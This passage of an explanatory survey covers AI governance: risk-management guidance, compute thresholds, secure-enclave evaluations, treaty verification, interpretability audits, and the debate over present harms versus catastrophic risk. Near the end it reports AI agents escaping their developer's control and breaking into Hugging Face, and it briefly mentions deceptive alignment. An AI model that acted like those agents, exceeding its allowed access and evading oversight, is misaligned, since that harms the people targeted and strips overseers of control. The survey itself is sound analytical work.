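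Who accepts an invitation also matters. Organizers might invite 200 investors, of whom 20 are already worried about AI. If 90% of the worried investors and 10% of the others accept, 18 from each group will attend. Half the attendees will be worried about AI, compared with a tenth of those invited. More roundtables would not correct this if the organizers recruited the same way.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a literature review with 29 authors, covers five stages of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Ziosi and colleagues look for three kinds of problem at each stage. Experts may disagree about the science, AI companies' practices may conflict with established risk management, or companies may fail to do what experts agree on. The distinction is useful because more research could settle a scientific dispute but won't make a company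 follow advice it already accepts.

The review also reveals a weakness in Berkeley's guidance. One of the profile's nine minimum steps is to identify foreseeable misuse, but Ziosi and colleagues find that methods for doing this are still immature, especially for the most advanced models, and that most organizations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer could therefore follow the step in good faith and still overlook the most important misuses.

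Ziosi and colleagues propose no solutions and don't claim that their list is complete. They also warn that a stage may have few listed problems only because researchers understand it poorly. Not every author necessarily agrees with everything in the paper.

### What expert agreement can establish

When many specialists review a set of instructions and find them sensible, readers can be more confident that the instructions are clear and that the authors haven't overlooked an obvious danger. Engineers can say whether a company could carry out a step, and lawyers can spot conflicts with existing law. But their agreement can't show that a step prevents harm, because they may all rely on the same untested assumption.

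It counts for even less if the same people keep being consulted. Besides Madkour and Newman, at least nine of the 29 authors listed for the paper by Ziosi and colleagues appear among the people thanked in Berkeley's version 1.1. The overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and these people may well be the best qualified, but it means the Oxford paper and the Berkeley profile don't count as two independent opinions.

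Participants' backgrounds can also influence which risks receive attention. Barrett's main research interests include catastrophic risks, and the funders of version 1.1 included Open Philanthropy, which also supported Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The profile also covers discrimination, privacy and human rights at some length, but a group of labor lawyers and discrimination researchers might have chosen a different nine steps. The Oxford paper was written mainly by people from universities and nonprofits, none of whom lists a leading AI developer as an affiliation. They have less reason to protect those companies, but may not know what makes a safeguard hard to use inside one.

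### Why voluntary guidance may still matter

The Berkeley researchers don't think voluntary guidance is enough. In 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board briefly removed the company's chief executive, Barrett and colleagues wrote that the upheaval showed commitments are fragile when they depend on executives' support. They called for mandatory standards and for regulators with the power and money to enforce them. Competition also weakens voluntary commitments, because a company that delays a model for testing may lose customers to one that doesn't.

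Voluntary guidance can be useful before a law exists, and researchers can revise it faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Regulators can also borrow from it, as Barrett and colleagues hope they will.

Customers and investors can press for Berkeley's controls without waiting for a regulator. An airline could write them into its contract with the company that supplies the AI agent handling its refunds, and a pension fund could ask the airline's board whether it had done so. The supplier might adopt only the cheapest steps and still advertise that it follows the profile. To check, the airline could ask for the agent's list of permissions and its log of blocked actions, though it would still need a way to confirm that the supplier had not edited them.

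## Technical AI governance as a way to check that rules are followed

An airline that asks its supplier for an AI agent's log of blocked actions can't easily tell whether the supplier has edited it. Each night, the supplier could run the log through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and send the airline the string. Changing any line of the log would change the string. If the airline later hashes the log it receives and gets the same string, it knows the log hasn't changed since that night, though not that it was complete in the first place.

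Tools like this belong to technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI." Researchers in this field help other people decide on rules, check that they are followed, and enforce them, whereas alignment researchers try to make the systems themselves behave better. For example, the definition covers a method that lets a regulator measure bias in hiring software, but not a training method that reduces the bias.

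The work can also come before any rule exists. Researchers who track advances in video generation, for instance, can warn officials that deepfakes are about to become a bigger problem. They can also tell officials whether a planned rule is technically possible to enforce.

### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues arrange the field's open problems in a grid of capacities and targets. Capacities are the things people need to be able to do, and targets are the parts of AI they apply to: data, computing power, models and their algorithms, and deployment (real-world use).

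| Capacity | What it allows people to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluate AI systems and their effects | Search a training dataset for social security numbers |
| Access | Study systems and data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Let a researcher analyze chatbot logs without learning who the users are |
| Verification | Check what developers claim | Confirm that a developer trained a model on the dataset it named |
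| Security | Protect systems from theft, misuse and tampering | Stop an intruder from copying a model |
| Operationalization | Turn laws and principles into technical steps | Turn a duty to avoid discrimination into a test that hiring software must pass |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Follow how AI develops and what it does to society | Estimate how much electricity AI data centers use |

The first four capacities apply to each target separately. Verifying data, for example, is a different problem from verifying which country a chip is in. The last two capacities apply to all the targets together.

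Policymakers have sometimes relied on techniques before anyone knew whether they would work. *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025) gives the example of watermarks, which are hidden signals in AI-generated content that software can detect. Policymakers promoted watermarks although researchers were unsure they could withstand attempts at removal.

A rule can also fail because its technical definition is badly chosen. After the 2022 US export controls, Nvidia sold a chip in China called the A800, which complied with the limits but could still handle complex AI tasks. Reuel and colleagues report that it was a top seller in China until the US revised the rule a year later.

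### Counting to 10²⁵

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations, such as additions or multiplications).

One way to estimate the total starts from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and from its training text, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. This gives a common approximation:

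training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, 10% below the threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% above it.

The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training operations = chips × top speed per chip × share of top speed achieved × seconds

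Suppose the developer has 20,000 chips. Each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but achieves only 40% of that speed because it often waits for data. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ operations in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. The run with 15 trillion tokens takes about 13 days, and the run with 20 trillion takes a little over 17.

A regulator needs several facts to trust the first estimate. One is how many parameters the model uses for each token, since some models use only a fraction of them. Training a model that has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token on 15 trillion tokens takes 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but putting all 400 billion into the formula would give ten times as much. Another is how often the developer reused the same text, since each pass adds operations. Under the Act's preamble, other work also counts, such as fine-tuning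 and generating artificial training data. If the developer of the smaller model had used a model of the same size to generate 6 trillion tokens of such data, at two operations per parameter per token, that would add 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and bring the total to just over 10²⁵.

The share of top speed is the hardest figure in the hardware estimate to check. At 30% instead of 40%, the chips would perform only 7.5 × 10²⁴ operations in the same 14.5 days. The top speed depends on how precisely the chips store numbers, because they calculate faster with less precise numbers. The regulator must also know that the chips were working on this model and not on something else.

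Comparing the two estimates can show when a developer may have underreported its training. Suppose the developer reports training on 15 trillion tokens, but its cloud bill shows 20,000 chips running for 18 days. Either the chips ran at only 29% of their top speed, or the developer did more training than it reported. An inspector could then ask for records of how fast the chips ran.

The comparison is a much weaker check if the developer supplies all the figures. Cloud companies already collect general data on their customers' work, according to Reuel and colleagues, but it is an open question whether they can reliably recognize a large training run from this data without intruding on customers' privacy. A customer could also disguise the work or split it between providers. For example, if two cloud companies each supplied 6 × 10²⁴ operations, each would see only a run well below the threshold.

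Even an exact count of the operations used to train a model wouldn't show how dangerous it is. Better training methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 1.5 × 10²⁴ in three years and fall below the threshold with its abilities unchanged. A small model trained on biological data could be riskier than a large one that writes advertisements. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

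Computation is still useful as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test, and the threshold spares small companies that could not afford so many chips. The Act also lets developers contest the presumption and lets the Commission add models below the threshold, so mistakes in either direction can be corrected. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide which models to examine closely, but that examination has to look at the models themselves.

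### Testing a model without handing it over

Structured access gives outsiders controlled use of an AI system without giving them a copy. In its simplest form, which is already common, evaluators send questions to a model over the internet and read the answers. They can't inspect its weights (the values of its parameters) or its training data. They also have to trust the company not to keep their questions and use them to prepare a later model for the same test. If the company sent them the weights instead, it would risk losing its most valuable property.

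OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tries to protect both sides with a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. It worked as follows:

1. Each side provided a mock version of its secret material, with the same format but invented contents.
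2. A researcher used the mock versions to write the test code, and set rules on how the enclave could use the real material and who would see the results.
3. Both sides read and approved the code. They could also check the enclave, whose hardware signs a record of the software running on it. An outside service confirms the signature.
4. The real model and questions traveled to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

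The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, and all but 71 seconds went to agreeing on what to run. The trial involved no actual secrets, since the model, GPT-2, was already public and the questions came from five rows of a public biology dataset. Trask and colleagues also warn that on larger groups of chips, the timing of messages between them could reveal something about the model.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial that used real confidential material. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report that outside evaluators tested a proprietary Gemini model without seeing its weights, while Google could not see the evaluators' questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the evaluators were the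 AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute. They used unpublished questions from the Singapore institute and from the benchmarking group MLCommons.

This is much better evidence than the 2024 trial, but both accounts come from participants. The test used one of Google's lighter models and ran on Google's cloud, so the evaluators depended on the enclave to keep their questions from Google. An enclave also can't show that the tested model is the one customers get unless someone compares the two.

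Keeping test questions secret also makes errors in them harder to find. Outside researchers found the faulty tasks in the airline benchmark that Princeton used, but a company whose model fails a secret test can't check the questions itself. Someone the company trusts has to check them first.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* concludes that routine outside testing will require both infrastructure that works at scale and simpler bureaucratic procedures.

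The 2025 paper presents OpenMined's software as a sign that both are achievable. NIST is working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use what it learns in voluntary standards.

### Checking an agreement between rivals

Two governments that limit AI by treaty have a harder version of the same problem, because each may suspect the other of cheating and neither wants to reveal its models. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces possible. But an inspector who gets hold of a model's weights, unlike one who looks at a missile, might leave with a working copy.

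Suppose two states agree that neither will deploy a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until it passes a test for help with biological weapons. Under the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose, one state would show its compliance to the other like this:

1. Both states inspect the hardware in the data centers covered by the treaty and then monitor it continuously, so that no one can secretly rewire it.
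2. While the first state trains its model, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments. Like the airline's nightly string, these fix what the data and code were without revealing them.
3. The first state later sends the real data and code, in encrypted form, to a neutral data center that both states built and guard together.
4. Computers there check the material against the commitments. If the state has substituted a harmless model, the strings won't match.
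5. The neutral center runs the second state's secret test on the model. The first state never sees the questions, the second never sees the model, and only the agreed result comes out.

The commitments could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have, or from new devices that record the traffic between chips. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of concentrated work to build and install, while new features inside chips would take years. They also say the cost and difficulty of using the devices on a large scale are unknown.

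None of this helps if a state trains the model somewhere it hasn't declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the think tank RAND, therefore adds two checks. Inspectors have to account for all the work done in known data centers and look for hidden ones. In 30 days, the 20,000 chips in the earlier example can perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If a state declares a single training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵, it has to explain what the chips did with the rest, which is nearly enough to train the smaller model too. Power meters could help measure the total, but Baker and colleagues list converting power use accurately into computation as an unsolved problem.

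They recommend using several independent methods, so that a state would have to defeat all of them. These include security features in chips, network devices and sensors, as well as whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on the last three soon because they need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls whistleblowers and interviews likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are reasonably more cautious, because these methods depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

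Harack (April 2026) wrote in *AI Verification* that the method OpenMined tried in 2024 "could be applied at scale today." The trial was too small to support that claim. It used GPT-2 and five rows of data, and its organizers listed larger tests as future work. Harack is more careful about state secrets, and warns against relying on current enclaves if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

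| Method | Status in October 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating training computation from a developer's records | Works now | Someone has to check the records |
| Questioning a model over the internet | Works now | Evaluators can't see inside the model |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Could start now | Depends on people's willingness to talk |
| Testing in a secure enclave | Prototype | Little experience with real secrets |
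| Accounting for computation with power meters | Proposed | No accurate way to convert power into operations |
| Network devices that produce commitments | Proposed | Unknown cost and difficulty at scale |
| Neutral data center | Proposed | Rivals must agree on where to put it and how to guard it |

Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort would make rules for data centers verifiable, but would make rules for AI-enabled weapons verifiable only to a limited extent. Their forecast is more credible because they assumed difficult conditions, such as developers spreading training across many small sites. It still depends on governments paying for the work and letting rivals inspect their hardware. The RAND paper is not fully independent support, because Miles Brundage of AVERI co-wrote both papers.

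### Oxford's plan to audit models from the inside

The Oxford initiative, co-led by the political scientist Robert Trager and a machine learning researcher, combines technical and political research. Trager and the initiative's technical director, Fazl Barez, are two of the verification report's 27 authors. Harack, the report's lead author, has worked in international relations, semiconductor physics and software engineering.

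The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International AI Governance* describes its international research on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and preventing war. Recent publications include a blueprint for countries to develop advanced AI together and a review of the international AI summits. The Oxford Martin School lists technical work on generating test environments for risky AI behavior and on robot safety. Barez and Maike Osborne, the other co-director, have argued that existing measurements can't show whether humans are losing control of AI.

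*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes an AI agent that would help auditors look inside models. Interpretability researchers study what happens within a model as it produces an answer, but their findings rarely mean much to a doctor or a regulator. With the proposed agent, a doctor who doubted a diagnosis, for example, could ask why the model had made it. The agent would form a hypothesis about which internal parts were responsible, test it, and explain the result in medical terms. If the doctor found a mistake, the agent would compare several ways of changing the model, choose one with few side effects, and check that the change had worked.

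This system is still an untested research agenda. Some parts exist, including Query Circuits, a 2025 method by Wu and Barez for tracing how information flows through a model as it answers a single question. Barez says his team still has to build the complete system (Foresight Institute, *Fazl Barez*).

The plan has two features that an auditor would want. It doesn't assume that the model's written reasoning is accurate, because such reasoning often doesn't match what happened inside the model. It also judges an explanation by whether it helps experts catch errors, not by whether they like it. The second feature matters because people in Oxford's medical experiment recommended a chatbot that had not helped them. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internals, which a secure enclave might one day provide without exposing them.

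In one of Barez's examples, a patient has a cough and shortness of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The system finds that the model gave too little weight to the flight and to jet lag, which Barez treats as the more likely explanation, and adjusts the model. But long flights also raise the risk of a blood clot in the lung, which can cause these symptoms. A change that made the model favor jet lag could lead it to reassure a patient who needs emergency care.

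Barez intends such corrections to be permanent and to apply to similar future cases. A doctor's mistake could therefore affect patients the doctor never meets. The agent would check for side effects, but it could detect this one only if someone had included blood clots in its tests.

### Political choices in technical settings

A common objection to technical governance is that people who build or adjust a tool may make decisions for everyone else without anyone noticing, and the doctor's correction is a small example of this. Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes for social problems, partly because the fixes can escape democratic oversight. They also note that hardware for monitoring the largest training runs could be used to spy on people who use the same chips for legitimate work.

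Their grid leaves out companies' internal processes because the problems there are mostly not technical. That is sensible for a list of technical problems, but a regulator who used it as a checklist could overlook management decisions like the ones that left OpenAI's agents poorly isolated before they broke into Hugging Face.

In the treaty example, engineers also have to decide how large a gap between declared and measured computation should raise an alarm, because power meters are never exact. If they chose 5%, a state with 20,000 chips could divert 1,000 of them to a secret model and reach 10²⁵ operations in about 290 days. If they chose 1%, the state could divert only 200 chips and would need almost four years, but honest measurement errors would lead to more accusations of cheating. This tradeoff between undetected cheating and false accusations could end up being settled in a technical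 annex that few politicians read.

Harack and colleagues leave governments to decide how certain they must be that others comply, what they will give up for more certainty, and whether to exempt less powerful hardware such as gaming chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that whoever operates the monitoring system can't use it alone against a rival.

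A written number also has an advantage over an inspector's private judgment, because legislators can see it, argue about it and change it. Engineers would first have to explain what the number does, since few politicians would have an opinion on a 5% tolerance. Most would have an opinion on whether a rival should be able to train a banned model in under ten months.

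## The dispute over present harms and catastrophic risks

AI researchers disagree about whether to address present harms or catastrophic risks first. Governments could inspect each other's data centers to prevent very large harms from the most advanced models, for example, but those inspections would not help an older job applicant whom hiring software ranks 300th out of 400.

Some researchers prioritize harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and unsafe products, while others prioritize catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as mass-casualty misuse or loss of human control. Researchers often call the two camps "AI ethics" and "AI safety", though much safety research has nothing to do with extinction.

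| | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Typical evidence | Injured people, audits, systems in use | Tests of models' abilities, theory, forecasts |
| Who is responsible | Companies and agencies that sell or use a harmful system | Developers who lose control of a system, people who misuse it, governments that race |
| Preferred remedies | Equality and liability law, limits on use, a say for affected people | Technical alignment, tests before release, security, treaties |

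Some people don't fit on either side of the dispute. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts about the top misconception in this area. One answered that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not an evil AI. Another thought people wrongly expected catastrophe to come from a rogue machine and overlooked slow harms to society that accumulate. Alignment researchers call a similar idea gradual disempowerment.

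### Where the centers stand

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute at New York University in 2017 to study AI's social effects. Now independent, it concentrates on the power of large technology companies, so it belongs mainly on the present-harms side. The Oxford Internet Institute also leans toward present harms. Its researchers tested chatbots on members of the public, and Sandra Wachter faulted EU liability proposals for neglecting harms such as bias.

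Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk has the clearest catastrophic-risk agenda, covering engineered pandemics and climate change as well as AI. But its researchers also advised the European Commission on what became the AI Act, which mostly regulates ordinary uses such as hiring and credit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative works on treaties and loss of control, so its agenda is closer to the Cambridge centre's than to the Oxford Internet Institute's. However, it also studies how countries could share AI's benefits.

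Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity addresses both present harms and catastrophic risks. It advises developers to look for catastrophic harm, and its guidance also covers discrimination and privacy. Princeton's center is hard to place on either side, because Narayanan and Kapoor reject extinction probabilities as a guide to policy but want more research on controlling AI agents. The security centers worry mainly about rivalry between states, which doesn't fit well in either category.

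### Whether talk of catastrophe displaces present harms

Critics of the focus on catastrophic risk often argue that it takes attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* raised this worry before ChatGPT existed. The worry became much more prominent in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in a July 2023 poll, and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey.

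The journal Nature responded to the wider debate with an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords similarly warned that apocalyptic concerns must not distract policymakers from nearer problems. Some critics add that talk of catastrophe suits technology companies, which would rather discuss future machines than the faults of their current products.

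Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. They ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

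Participants rated AI's ability to cause various harms, the likelihood of those harms within ten years, or how serious they would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read the headlines also rated AI as slightly more able to cause immediate harms.

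One result did suggest displacement. In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived seriousness of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The drop may have been due to chance, since the third and largest experiment found no significant change and a slight effect in the opposite direction. Participants in every group of the third experiment also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

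The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the displacement claim "simply is not true," which goes too far. A study participant can rate every risk 9 out of 10, but a legislative committee with ten days of hearings can't spend all ten on discrimination and all ten on biological weapons, and a foundation can't give the same $5 million to two research teams. Public worry influences such decisions, but so do lobbying and donors' interests. The committee could move three hearings from discrimination to weapons even if the public remained just as worried about discrimination.

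The experiments also measured the effect of five headlines, not years of news coverage. Hoes was more careful than the commentators, saying only, in a University of Zurich statement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the results as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

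The evidence on money and official time is mixed. Three of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. But in the same week, President Biden issued an executive order that covered bias, privacy and jobs, and ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. None of this shows what governments and foundations would have done without the talk of extinction.

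*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, and their share stayed between 5% and 7%. At the machine learning and language processing conferences alone, the ethics share fell to 4.2%.

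The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, when it should have fallen if safety research had simply replaced ethics research. But the smaller share of ethics papers at the largest conferences is compatible with milder displacement, in which new researchers and money go mostly to safety. Testing this would require following particular grants and hires, and comparing funders that took up catastrophic risk with similar funders that didn't.

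### Documented injuries or larger dangers

Even if talk of catastrophe did not distract from present harms, funders with limited money would still have to choose between the two. The argument for prioritizing documented harms is that they have already happened, their victims can be identified, and researchers can measure whether a remedy helps. Silva and Oduro cite a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care, and language models with a hidden bias against speakers of African American English.

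They also argue that whether the field calls a harm "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who gets hurt rather than how badly. Following the theorist Sylvia Wynter, they say that Western thought has treated the well-being of prosperous white men as the well-being of humanity. They trace part of the safety movement's origins to eugenics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a related objection on behalf of poorer countries, and quotes a complaint by one of its own authors about people who try to minimize future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering."

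This history may help explain why safety researchers overlook some victims. But it isn't evidence about whether an advanced model could help someone make a virus, and a disaster of that kind would also harm Black communities and poor countries. Requiring documentation also favors injuries that are easy to document over those that often aren't, such as discrimination in hiring. A government that acted only on documented injuries couldn't act until someone had already been harmed.

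Researchers on the other side argue that a possible catastrophe, even if unlikely, justifies early work because of its size. The title of the essay *Big bang, low bar*, written partly in reply to Nature's editorial, expresses the principle that the larger the disaster, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Even a small chance of a huge catastrophe can seem a persuasive reason to fund research, but the argument depends on knowing how small the chance is. A one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so a research program that removed 1% of the danger would save 80 lives on average. If the chance were one in 100 million, the same program would save less than one. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about forecasts, nobody can tell these two probabilities apart, so the calculation can justify almost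 any budget.

The size of a harm is therefore a good reason to investigate it but a poor reason to rank it above everything else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommends only "some immediate research attention" to the risks of very advanced AI, because nobody knows when it will arrive and it could plausibly come within the century. That is hard to object to, since research on controlling AI may take years and can't all wait until the dangerous system exists. It also leaves plenty of room for work on hiring software. The disagreement is about how to divide attention between present and future harms, which neither the number of present victims nor the size of a future disaster can settle alone.

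### How separate the two research communities are

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured whether the two sides work together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords to label each one as safety, ethics or mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

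They also counted how many pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were linked by a chain of up to five co-authorships. Only 16.9% were, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so the gap between the two groups is real but moderate.

Their claim that contact depends on a handful of people is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two communities, but the figure was still 52.9% when community labels were assigned at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific authors connect any research network. More than half of the authors in the network also counted as mixed, because their papers used terms from both fields.

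The definition of "safety" makes a large difference here. Silva and Oduro checked 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety, and put only 27% of them in their own safety category. Most of the rest concerned the reliability of ordinary models or general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more often about ethics papers. Part of the gap that Roytburg and Miller found may therefore be between social researchers and engineers who improve image classifiers, most of whom may have no view on extinction.

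Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, treat this breadth as a strength. They reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, nearly all peer-reviewed, and sorted them by the type of risk they addressed. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred road sign that a system misreads. The smallest dealt with undesirable behavior and included the papers on extinction. They want people to see AI safety as a continuation of safety engineering in fields such as aviation. They argue that presenting it as a way to prevent extinction puts off researchers who care about safety but doubt that AI will cause extinction.

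The review's method made a broad result likely. Its search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary engineering. The search left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears, and ended in November 2023. The review shows that safety research includes many present problems, but it can't show what people who call themselves AI safety researchers mostly work on today.

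Even with a narrower definition, Silva and Oduro found little published research on catastrophe itself. Papers on deceptive models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk and keeping control of AI made up only 28 of their 2,182 safety papers. Here too, the conferences probably miss work that companies and nonprofits publish themselves. The two fields differed more clearly in their methods:

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
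|---|---|---|
| Automated scores | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Inspection of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Ethics researchers studied people far more often than safety researchers did, but most of them relied on automated scores too. The sociotechnical view still has little influence on either field's methods.

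### Institutions that could reduce both

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and catastrophic risks and argue that the same institutions can reduce both. A regulator that can demand records from a developer could use them to investigate a biased hiring tool or an escaped AI agent. Legal protection for outside testers would help those who check whether a model discriminates and those who check whether it gives help with weapons. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent both kinds of harm.

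The two kinds of safety can also interfere with each other, which is a practical reason to study them together. Silva and Oduro cite research on filters that remove toxic language and on training that makes models behave better. Several of these papers found that the methods harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. An engineer who tests only whether the filter blocks insults would miss this harm.

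Even a shared institution needs instructions, and these may cover only present harms or only catastrophic risks. Silva and Oduro note that the safety frameworks of leading AI companies mostly set out what to do when a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could escape control. Few have an equivalent trigger for discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. Staff time is also limited, and the EU's small unit for evaluating models can't investigate everything at once.

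Working on both present harms and catastrophic risks may have a political advantage. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that people worry more when they hear about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for advocacy and campaign organizations, so they know the problem well but also have a strategy to promote. If they are right, someone who mainly fears catastrophe has good reason to support campaigns on nearer harms.

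### The international report and Canada's projects

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is an example of cooperation. Its writers include Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, Jessica Newman of Berkeley, and Ben Bucknall and Patricia Paskov of Oxford. Arvind Narayanan and Geoffrey Hinton advised on it. Hinton said in 2023 that he considered digital intelligence replacing humans a more serious threat than discrimination. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. Companies, civil society groups, and a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organizations then commented on a full draft.

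The writers could cooperate partly because they summarize evidence without recommending specific policies, and no contributor has to agree with everything. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments risk locking in useless measures if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. They also discuss present harms alongside catastrophic risks. The chapter on misuse covers scams and fake intimate images as well as biological weapons, and the chapter on malfunctions covers everyday unreliability as well as loss of control.

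But the report has become narrower. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, while the 2026 edition omits these to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. Bengio explains that this complements other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel. Roytburg and Miller had complained that the 2025 report largely neglected bias, a criticism that fits the 2026 edition better. Hoes and Gilardi's surveys could not have detected this sort of displacement. How much it matters depends on whether officials also read the UN panel's work.

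Canada has moved in the other direction. Its AI Safety Institute funds a $27 million research program through CIFAR, a national research organization. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the program would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, privacy and discrimination, rather than extinction. The program's directors still used the first international report to help choose topics.

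In March 2026 the program chose eight projects based in the social sciences and humanities, which Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, describes. Several borrow questions from one side of the dispute and methods from the other:

- Semra Sevi and Can Mekik at Toronto will have voters talk to the same chatbot repeatedly, to learn whether familiarity makes it more persuasive. Earlier persuasion experiments did not test this.
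- Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, will study whether a chatbot's show of empathy leads people to trust bad medical advice. He treats this as a form of deceptive alignment, a term from research on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims.
- A team led by Victoria Lemieux at the University of British Columbia will work with Indigenous partners on a system that lets communities oversee how others use AI and their data.
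- Another team at British Columbia will combine economics and computer science to design certificates for AI in particular professions, such as healthcare.

The projects show what a government will fund under the name of AI safety, but they have only just begun, so it is too early to judge from them what such research achieves. The funding is also small, averaging a little over $125,000 per project.

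### Whether this year's agent incidents weaken the division

The escapes of AI agents in 2026 belong in both columns of the table at the start of this section. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they did documented harm to a company. They had also gone beyond their developer's control, a failure that catastrophic-risk researchers had warned about for years, often with little evidence beyond theory and laboratory tests.

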